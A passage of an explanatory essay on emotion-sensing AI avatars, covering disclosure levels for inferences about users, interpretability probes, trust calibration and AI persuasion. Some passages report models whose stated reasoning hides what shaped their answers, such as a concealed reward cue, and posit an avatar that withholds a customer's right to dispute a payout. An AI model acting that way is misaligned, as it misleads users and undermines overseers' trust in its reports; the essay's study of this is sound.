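An EU-funded project, iBorderCtrl, applied this kind of inference to border control, where errors could do people much more harm. Between 2016 and 2019, its partners developed an avatar border guard to question travelers over a webcam before their trip, asking, for instance, what was in their suitcase. Software analyzed small facial movements for signs of lying and contributed to a risk score for the human guards. The project ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

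The developers' published accuracy test had 32 participants, some of whom lied on the researchers' instructions. The software was right about three-quarters of the time. People who lie on request in a laboratory have far less to fear or lose than people who lie to a border guard. Honest travelers may also be nervous at the border.

A detector's flags are less reliable when few people lie. If one traveler in 1,000 lies, a detector that judges both liars and honest travelers correctly three-quarters of the time would flag about 250 honest travelers and would usually flag the liar. Fewer than one in 300 of the people flagged would be lying.

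In 2019, a reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly. The software marked four of her 16 answers as false. She learned this only because the outlet filed a request for her data under European privacy law.

In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked to see the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU agency that funded the research withheld much of the material to protect the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer sued in March 2019. In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had withheld too much, but that commercial interests could justify keeping some of it secret. Breyer appealed for fuller access, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

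## Five things a system could disclose

An insurer that wants to be open about its avatar can tell the customer five things. The table lists them as levels, each with words the avatar might use.

| Level | What the customer learns | What the avatar could say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is an AI | "I'm an AI, not a person." |
| 2 | It senses her | "While we talk, software analyzes your face, voice and gaze." |
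| 3 | What kinds of thing it infers | "It estimates your mood, for example whether you are frustrated or confused." |
| 4 | What it has inferred about her now | "At the moment it estimates that you may be frustrated." |
| 5 | How the inference changes what it says | "That is why I explained the remaining balance. Otherwise I would have moved on to your payment date." |

Level 2 requires more than a camera light, because the customer may assume that the camera only transmits her picture. A complete level 3 list would include any of age, gender and health that the system estimates. Level 4 is the system's conclusion about this customer at this moment, ideally with some indication of how uncertain it is. Level 5 is how that conclusion changed what the avatar said.

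None of the levels covers the insurer's motive. The level 5 statement would be the same whether the insurer meant the explanation to help her or to close the file.

The first three levels are the same for every customer, so the insurer can write them once. Software has to produce levels 4 and 5 in each conversation.

### One level without another

The levels run from general to specific, but a higher one doesn't include the lower ones. Nuance Labs promises that users will always know they are talking to an AI, which covers only level 1. Anam advises making the camera obvious and keeping the labels hidden, which covers level 2 but not level 4.

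A system can also disclose level 4 without level 2. If the avatar says "you seem frustrated," the customer may think it inferred this from her words. "I'll take this more slowly because of how you sound" discloses level 5 without level 4, since it reveals a change but not the conclusion behind it. An honest notice for the quiz avatar at LMU Munich would contain plenty at levels 2 and 5 and almost nothing at levels 3 and 4.

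A company can therefore publish a truthful notice that omits what a particular customer most wants to know. A rule that requires only "transparency" lets the company choose the level of disclosure.

### When, and to whom

The insurer can disclose levels 1 to 3 before the call, while the customer can still ask for a person instead. It can't disclose level 4 then, because the conclusion doesn't exist yet. It can disclose level 5 only as a general rule, such as "if you seem upset, the avatar will explain more slowly." Anam's standing instructions to its language model contain rules like this, which a company could publish.

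A customer who sees a wrong guess during the call can correct it before it affects much. But a display that changed as fast as Tavus's running description would be hard to follow while talking. Watching it might also change her expression, and therefore the next guess. The avatar could instead mention only the guesses that change its reply.

Disclosure on request interrupts nobody, but it helps only people who know there is something to ask about. The reporter who tried the border avatar got her results this way, through a data request afterward. Even at level 1, users can't assume they will get an honest answer. The UK AI Security Institute has published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves when asked. In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues describe the test and note that earlier ones were typically limited to English text and machine-written questions, which are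 quite different from a customer speaking to a face on a screen.

The insurer could also disclose to an auditor, such as a regulator or an outside tester. The customer is the better judge of level 4 because she knows whether she is frustrated, but she can't easily judge level 5 because she hears only one reply. An auditor with records of thousands of calls could compare customers whom the software labeled frustrated with similar customers whom it didn't. That might show whether the label led to fuller explanations or to fewer disputed payouts. The insurer would have to keep the labels to make this possible, which would create a lasting record of its customers' supposed moods.

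### When the guess is written down

Whether a company can disclose levels 4 and 5 depends on how it built the system. If the language model receives the guess as text, as in Anam's demonstration and Tavus's product, the developer can save that text and show it to the customer word for word. A company with this design can't plausibly claim that disclosing level 4 is technically infeasible.

The saved text may not include everything the system concluded, though. The language model also processes the customer's words and may infer more from them, such as that she is unlikely to appeal, without recording it anywhere.

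For level 5, the developer can delete the note about the customer's mood and generate the reply again. A language model's wording varies from run to run, so one comparison proves little. Suppose the avatar explains the remaining balance in nine of ten runs with the note and in three of ten without it (invented figures). The note then probably prompted the explanation, although the customer might have received it anyway. The insurer or an auditor could run this comparison after the call, since a live avatar would seldom have time.

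### Reading the guess from inside a model

In an end-to-end speech model, the guess may exist only in the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. Researchers often read these with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict something from them.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred from their typed text about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They did not study inferences about emotions. The chatbot, Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B, is long out of date, but later researchers still use the study as a reference point.

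Each of their probes estimates the probability that the user belongs to one category, such as "older adult":

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂₀*a*₅₁₂₀

The *a*'s are the 5,120 activations at one layer of the model, and the *w*'s are weights that training adjusts. A large positive *s* gives a probability close to 1.

Real conversations with labeled users were hard to find, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 artificial ones, each with a user of an assigned type. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is," and recorded the activations at its last word. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

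A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes and used their weights to push the model's activations toward, for example, "male" or "female." They asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, and GPT-4 matched the answers to their settings 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect it.

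### What people did with the dashboard

The finished dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the current guess for each attribute beside the chat, with a confidence percentage. Users could overrule a guess and regenerate the answer. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, 78% of the guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

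Many participants used the controls to find out what the chatbot would tell someone else. One man set his status to low, and the chatbot cut his ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The display alone gave participants level 4, and they worked out level 5 by changing a guess and comparing the answers.

Wrong guesses could be informative too. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. A level 4 display has to show what the system has inferred, even when the inference is wrong. If the avatar has wrongly classified the insurance customer as frustrated, the display has to show "frustrated."

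### Later ways of reading a model

The high accuracy of those probes is weak evidence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on short sequences in the text of the same conversations, without using the chatbot's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and the probes' scores all fell within its margin of error. The models that wrote the artificial users had been instructed to make the attribute show, which made it too obvious in the text. Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot has an internal picture of the user. The comparison doesn't address the experiments that changed the activations, which are separate evidence.

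In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 58,000 examples, mostly real conversations and adversarial prompts. They gave a language model each conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. Then they compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and passed these to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers as the first. The questions covered 13 attributes, including the user's emotional state, for which the options were neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

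For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on messages that stated or strongly hinted at the user's traits. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. Natural conversations are the harder test, and they are closer to the insurance avatar's situation because its customer doesn't say how they feel. A probe that works on "I am so frustrated" might fail when the customer only says "that's fine."

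Holmov and colleagues could also edit the 128 numbers to change what a model inferred. In one model, this changed the intended answer 78% of the time, but also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average. If an avatar had a "correct this" button, a customer who used it to remove "frustrated" might unknowingly change what the model had inferred about her income.

These methods need a list of attributes, and "resigned" is not on this one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no list. Researchers at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to turn activations into a few paragraphs of text and another to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activations, the more of the original information the text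 must contain.

They used the method to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the generated text indicated that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers traced the behavior to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. They had found both a wrong guess about a user and its effect on the reply, as levels 4 and 5 call for.

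But the generated text also contains false statements, including quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at neighboring points in the text. Unlike an auditor, a customer in the middle of a call can't apply those checks, and she might read an inference about herself that the avatar never made.

The Latent Mirror, so far only a proposal in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), would let people inspect what a model has inferred about them, including emotional cues. They could then suppress an inference and compare the replies, much as TalkTuner's users did with four attributes.

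### Asking the avatar itself

Having the avatar report its own guess would be simpler. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a workshop paper on conversational interfaces, Cox (2025) suggests that a chatbot could show users what it infers about their state of mind before it replies. The inference might appear as ordinary reasoning text, a cartoon thought bubble, or a score such as 0.82 for shame. Cox also suggests ways to express uncertainty, including multiple-choice questions.

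Cox's proposal is meant to help people open up by making them less afraid of judgment, but Cox has not tested it on users. In the sample text, the chatbot reasons that it will not judge the user. A developer could display this kind of reassurance whatever the system had inferred, so it counts as disclosure only if it matches what shaped the reply.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out such influences. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the research lab Transluce gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 users, along with tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. When the user was well known in AI, the models reported slightly less confidence in their predictions and graded answers slightly more harshly. Yet the models mentioned recognizing the user in their reasoning in only 118 of 14,066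 trials, or 0.84%. In tests of a wider set of models that focused on one well-known researcher, the rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models but 63% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The shifts were small, and for the Claude models in the main test the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. Recognizing a name is also different from reading a face. Still, the models' behavior depended on who the user was, and their reasoning rarely revealed this. When the researchers instead stated outright that the user worked on AI alignment, the reasoning mentioned the user much more often. An avatar's language model might likewise mention a written note on the customer's mood more often than a tone it had picked up from the audio.

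Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a starker omission when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after background instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in text generated from the model's activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often.

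In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, another Transluce study, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to extract a model's representation of its user from its activations, and it outperformed asking the model directly. This result is a reason for some caution about Holmov and colleagues' method, which uses a model's answers to questions as its standard. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations, which is closer to level 5.

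If the avatar says "I slowed down because you sounded upset," the insurer should check that explanation, for instance by playing the avatar the same words in a calm voice to see whether it still slows down.

### What the IEEE standard asks for

The engineering association IEEE publishes the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014-2024). The IEEE P7014 Working Group, which wrote it, says it covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. The insurance avatar does most of these. The standard is free to read, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

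In IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, the group's chair, Ben Bland, described what the group wanted from makers while it was still drafting. It wanted them to explain to anyone the system might affect how and why the system selects emotional data, builds models of emotional states and acts on them. That corresponds to levels 2, 3 and 5, as a general account of how the system works. Neither the group's request nor the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act clearly requires level 4. An insurer could explain in detail how its avatar detects frustration without telling this customer that it has detected hers.

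In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension for AI companions and assistants, the *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026). Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarizes the extension's 29 recommendations. Under them, makers should be honest that the product is a machine (level 1) and should not overstate what it understands.

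Such explanations are easiest to give when a system has a definite model of emotion. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) points out that a system's empathy can be incidental to how it works, and that approaches that avoid labeling emotions raise new governance questions. A company could truthfully say that its avatar assigns no emotion labels, even though the avatar speaks more softly to customers who sound unhappy. The company would have no label to report at level 4, but it could still measure that effect and disclose it at level 5.

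## Humanlike presence and calibrated trust

However much the insurer discloses, the customer still has to decide how far to rely on what the avatar tells her, and she can't check most of it during the call. The avatar's face, warm voice and seemingly attentive eyes may lead her to rely on it more, even though none of these is evidence that it has understood her policy.

### What calibrated trust means

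The usual definition of trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that may follow, but the two can differ. The customer might distrust the avatar and still accept its answer because she has no time to call back.

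Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but people can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them.

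Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See define resolution as how closely trust follows differences in capability, so a person's trust has low resolution if they trust a good system and a poor one about equally. They define specificity as how far trust attaches to one function or moment rather than the whole system. This matters for sensing avatars, which might be excellent at quoting a policy but poor at inferring emotions from faces. A customer with well-calibrated trust would then believe the avatar about her deductible but doubt it when it told her she seemed frustrated.

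### Competence and intentions

People can base their trust on how well a system performs, how it works, or why someone built it. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. Purpose corresponds to benevolence in a person and includes whether the person has a motive to lie.

People rarely dispute an autopilot's purpose, because the manufacturer and the pilot both want the plane to land safely. In the insurance example, the insurer wants the avatar to give accurate answers, but it may also want to close the customer's claim cheaply. The avatar could state the covered amount correctly, explain it kindly, and never mention that she can dispute the payout. It would score perfectly on a test of factual accuracy, but she would be wrong to assume that it had told her everything she would want to know.

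A user can trust an avatar too much even if it never makes an error. Telling her whose goals it serves might help, but telling her how accurate it is wouldn't.

### How more trust can mean worse calibration

Suppose an insurer gives the same 100 answers about its policies through a text chat and through an avatar, and 70 of them are right. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Right answers followed (of 70) | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | Gap |
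|---|---|---|---|
| Text users | 60 (86%) | 12 (40%) | 46 points |
| Avatar users | 66 (94%) | 24 (80%) | 14 points |

Avatar users follow 90 answers and text users follow 72, so by this count people trust the avatar more. But 12 of the 18 additional answers are wrong. The gap in the last column is the percentage of right answers people follow minus the percentage of wrong answers they follow. It would be 100 points for someone who could always tell right answers from wrong ones, and 0 for someone who couldn't tell them apart at all.

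Some researchers measure calibration differently. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking trust while people use AI, defines the error as

Δ = *H* − *M*

where *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If Δ is above a chosen threshold, the person trusts the system too much, and if it is equally far below zero, too little. With the share of answers followed as a rough stand-in for trust, Δ is 2 points for text users (72 minus 70) and 20 for avatar users. The two measures agree here, but they don't have to. Someone who followed 70 answers at random would have a perfect Δ of zero while following 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

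Studies often count only how frequently people follow an AI's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used that count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the concepts differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) draws on a stricter definition, under which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. An experiment can test this only if some of the advice is wrong.

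More trust isn't always harmful, even when it narrows the gap. Suppose the insurer improved its system until 95 of 100 answers were right, and both groups kept following right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Avatar users would then follow a right answer or reject a wrong one about 91 times out of 100, and text users about 84 times. The text users' extra caution would now lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones. But avatar users would still accept four of the five wrong answers, and one of those might be about the deadline for disputing a payout.

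Real data show similar patterns, though not yet for avatars. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more found the correct answer more often when the chatbot was right and less often when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one presentation, people followed more of the right advice than with another (77.4% vs. 67.8%) and more of the wrong advice (64.6% vs. 56.2%), though the second difference could be due to chance. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice followed was 12 to 13 points with both presentations, so people followed the AI more without getting better at spotting its errors.

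A change in wording produced a larger improvement. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers, who followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones on the clearer questions. With a version framed around the health department, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and only 9.1% of incorrect ones, a gap of 81.4 points, although the estimate is imprecise. The result is surprising, since an official label could easily have made people accept everything, and it is worth replicating. It suggests that a system's description of itself can greatly affect how well people calibrate their trust, with or without a face.

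### Why a face might change trust

One explanation is that people respond socially to computers without deciding to. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply the rules of human conversation, such as politeness, to machines they know to be machines. A face and a voice would strengthen this tendency. If this is right, telling the insurance customer that the avatar is an AI may do little to change her response, because it never depended on her thinking the avatar was a person.

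The other explanation is that a human form leads people to expect human abilities, such as remembering what someone said a minute ago or noticing that an answer makes no sense. An avatar that lacks them disappoints people more than a text box would. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews research on both explanations. An automatic social response should raise trust whether or not the avatar performs well, while raised expectations should make trust fall faster once it makes mistakes. Telling people about the avatar's limits in advance should help more if raised expectations are the cause.

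A face can also put people off. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost but not quite human and start to seem eerie. This drop in liking is called the uncanny valley. Alipour and colleagues examined 53 studies of how it affects trust. Many reported that eeriness lowers trust, while others found no significant effect. Some of the studies did not produce the eerie reaction at all.

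Most of these studies used still pictures or imagined situations and asked people how much they trusted what they saw. That can show whether a face makes a good first impression, but not whether the insurance customer would catch the avatar's mistakes, because a picture contains no advice to check.

### How people rate humanlike agents

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), the largest of the experiments on humanlike features, examines voice. In it, 2,165 adults in the United States put 20 prepared questions about topics such as medication, travel and cooking to a simulated AI system. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The text was the same apart from an introductory line that referred to the system as either "I" or "the system."

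People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The voice contained no information about accuracy, so presentation alone affected how competent the system seemed. But the voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or, in general, whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. If they would check just as often, the higher ratings might do little harm. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would do. It also didn't deliberately mix right and wrong answers, so the higher ratings could even have been better calibrated than the lower ones.

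*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of an AI agent, ranging from "bot#15789" with a picture of a computer to "David" with a human photo and a conversational style. The conversational style did the most to make the agent seem human. The photo had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name had none by itself. The agent's design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found it. A moving, speaking avatar is a much stronger cue than a photo, so these findings may not apply to avatars.

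*To Embody or Not* (Wang, Quek and colleagues, 2025) found that students rated a realistic avatar as less competent than a text chatbot. Twenty students in Singapore ranked survival items after an imagined plane crash, once with a talking on-screen man and once with the chatbot. Both ran on the same small language model, which is now outdated. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the avatar's competence at 3.54 and the chatbot's at 4.26. Six complained that the avatar just agreed with them, while two said this of the chatbot. Only eight found the avatar useful, compared with 17 for the chatbot.

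This fits the idea of raised expectations, since people may expect someone with a face to have their own opinions. However, the avatar conversations were always about a desert and the chatbot conversations always about a frozen forest, so the students' ratings may reflect differences in conversation quality unrelated to the face. With this confound and a sample of 20 people, the study gives good reason to doubt that a face always impresses people, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

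An avatar's manner can also affect how competent it seems, so developers might be able to use it to calibrate users' trust. In *Towards Trust Calibration in Socially Interactive Agents*, Galland, Clavel and Ochs (2026) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to write speech, gestures and facial expressions for an avatar guiding someone out of a park with traps. They told the model to show low, medium or high ability. The low-ability guide said "Uh" and looked confused, while the high-ability guide nodded firmly and looked confident.

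Sixty people rated videos of such guides, half judging levels of ability and half judging levels of benevolence. On a scale from −2 to 2, their willingness to follow the guide's advice averaged 0.01 when it showed low ability, 0.85 for medium and 0.77 for high. So viewers did notice hesitation, although they couldn't distinguish medium from high ability. An insurer could make its avatar hesitate when its answer is uncertain.

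Without such instructions, the avatar would rarely hesitate. When Galland and colleagues left ability out of the instructions, their classifier labeled 96.45% of GPT-5.4's output as high-ability behavior. An avatar with that default would look about equally sure of its right and wrong answers, so the customer would lose a cue that people often give each other. Galland and colleagues did not test whether matching the avatar's manner to its reliability would help people reject wrong advice.

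### What people do with the advice

People do not always follow the agent they like better. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they switched to its answer. In another, about moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges, people liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people.

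The university presents this as a reason to make agents robotic when safety depends on people obeying them. That makes sense when the agent is right, but when it is wrong, people are safer with the humanlike version because it is easier to ignore. The university's account gives no sample sizes and doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so it shows a difference in influence but not in calibration. The trivia result also compares people who rated the agent differently, and they may have differed in other ways, such as confidence in their own answers.

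In a 2019 experiment, Kulms and Kopp found a different mismatch. According to Alipour and colleagues, participants tended to report more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but the quality of its advice, not its appearance, affected how far they relied on that advice during the task. If that holds for current avatars, the customer might report more trust in a humanlike avatar and still judge its answers on their merits.

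People can be bad at judging advice even from a machine with no face. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know its opinions were random, and they never learned whether they had been right.

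In the first experiment, with 135 people, the robot was either a life-size humanoid in the room or a projection of one. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often people followed it. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how humanlike the robot was. When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answer 67.9% of the time with an expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a plain machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its opinions only in a text box. The advice was random, so following it more often could only make people worse at the task. Nearly all of the overreliance occurred even with the text box. Speaking and reacting to people's choices seem to have added about three percentage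 points, and the humanoid body seems to have added nothing more.

The task had little to do with social skill, and a humanlike body might matter more when the advice concerns people, but the evidence on that is thin. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people predict incomes, repeat offenses and dating outcomes with advice from three AI advisers. In one version, the advisers had photos, names and a conversational tone. The 88 people who saw that version were about as accurate as those who saw plain advisers, with no significant difference in any task. The groups had only about 30 people each, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

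More realistic rendering may not matter much once an avatar looks human. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people in mixed-reality headsets three minutes to deactivate a beeping device. Two avatars of the same actor, one a modeled 3D character and the other built from a depth-camera recording, stood beside the device and gave conflicting instructions about which box to open and which cable to pull.

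Participants rated the two avatars' ability identically, and their ratings of benevolence, integrity and overall trust did not differ significantly. In 65% of the 57 analyzable conflicts between the avatars' instructions, people followed the instruction they heard first. Under time pressure, speaking order seems to have mattered more than how the avatars were rendered. But the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and it had no version without an avatar. Both sets of instructions also led to success, so nobody could rely on wrong advice.

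Embodied agents can still influence choices. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), avatars shifted product choices more than a text chatbot did, but this doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The evidence suggests that a voice or a confident manner can make an agent seem more capable without making it more accurate. The effect on what people do is small in some experiments and reversed in others. None of these experiments compared a talking avatar with text while separately counting how often people followed right and wrong advice, so the drop from 46 to 14 points in the invented example is possible but untested.

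### Trust in whose interest the avatar serves

Researchers have studied trust in an adviser's intentions even less. In most of these experiments, the adviser had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so participants could misjudge how good it was but had little reason to ask whose interests it served.

Ratings of benevolence are a partial substitute, but they may not be independent of perceived competence. When Galland and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to make the guide seem less able, viewers also rated it as caring less about them, though its motives had not changed. The low-ability version's average benevolence score was −0.05, compared with 0.50 for medium ability and 0.35 for high. If people generally judge this way, an insurer that made its avatar look more competent might also make it seem more caring, whatever the insurer's goals.

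In another of Scott-Sharoni's experiments, which comes closer to a conflict of interest, participants played a prisoner's dilemma against an AI agent. Each player could cooperate or gain by betraying the other. Participants facing a humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, while those facing a robotic one stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. So a human form might make people quicker to resent bad intentions, at least when they can see them. Players could see a betrayal in the score, but the insurance customer would have no such sign that the avatar had failed to mention her right to dispute the payout.

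Another kind of trust is the willingness to tell an agent something private. In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk to a virtual human on a screen, in an interview modeled on a clinic's intake appointment. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults took part. The researchers told some that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, those who believed it was automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and disclosed more.

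A companion paper, *It's Only a Computer*, helps explain why. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues separately varied what people believed about the interviewer and who was really operating it. People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less resistance to disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a human was operating it affected only how usable participants found the system.

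This is good news for a clinic, because patients who are less embarrassed give doctors better information. It is less clearly good for the insurance customer. "I'm an AI, not a person" is the most basic disclosure an insurer can make, and it might lead her to say more than she would to a human claims handler. Lucas and colleagues attributed the effect to the sense that nobody is observing or judging. But an insurer can keep the recording, let employees review it, and use it in deciding her next claim. The disclosure could therefore mislead her about who will learn what she says, even though it is true.

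The 2014 study did not test whether people's openness was justified, and it did not compare an avatar with text. To test trust in intentions, researchers could use advisers that are equally accurate but serve different interests. They could instruct one to get the user the best payout and another to settle for as little as possible without making a false statement, then present each through text and through an avatar. If people relied on the second adviser more when they saw its face than when they read its messages, the avatar would be making the conflict of interest harder for them to notice. Researchers could then repeat the comparison after telling users whom each adviser worked for, to see whether a one-sentence disclosure removed the effect.

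## Whether sensing the user makes an agent more persuasive

If the insurance customer accepts the partial payout, the avatar may have influenced her in three ways. It explained what covers the remaining balance, an argument that might have worked just as well in an email. It had a face and a voice, and it offered the explanation just after her gaze dropped, in a tone chosen to suit her. Only the timing and tone depend on sensing. A company that tested its avatar against a plain web form would see only the combined effect, so even a large drop in disputed payouts wouldn't show that sensing had contributed anything.

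A notice about sensing is more useful if sensing itself makes an agent more persuasive, apart from the effects of its arguments, face and voice. Researchers have thoroughly tested the effects of arguments, but they have done less research on faces and voices and hardly any on sensing.

### What arguments do without a face

The best evidence on persuasion through argument comes from typed conversations, in which the agent has no face, voice or sensors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a leading AI model or a human, and participants didn't know which. AI raised agreement by about 13 points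 compared with a nonpolitical chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and limited its replies to about 55 words. It then did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them.

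The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the limits changed both speed and length, so the claims may not be the whole explanation. Accuracy seems to have mattered less than quantity. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

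The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were not measurably more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders were describing their own approach, and some may have listened less well than they thought. Still, the result hints that an avatar may not become more persuasive by listening better, such as by responding to a user's frustration.

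Text can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested, and xAI's Grok was the least.

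The AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later. This is reassuring about elections but less so about insurance claims, where the customer only has to stay persuaded long enough to accept the payout.

An avatar loses part of the advantage of text when it speaks, because a 294-word reply would take two minutes at about 150 words a minute, and few customers would listen to all of it. A talking avatar might therefore persuade people less than a chat window on the same website, unless its face, voice or sensing compensates.

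### What a face and a voice add

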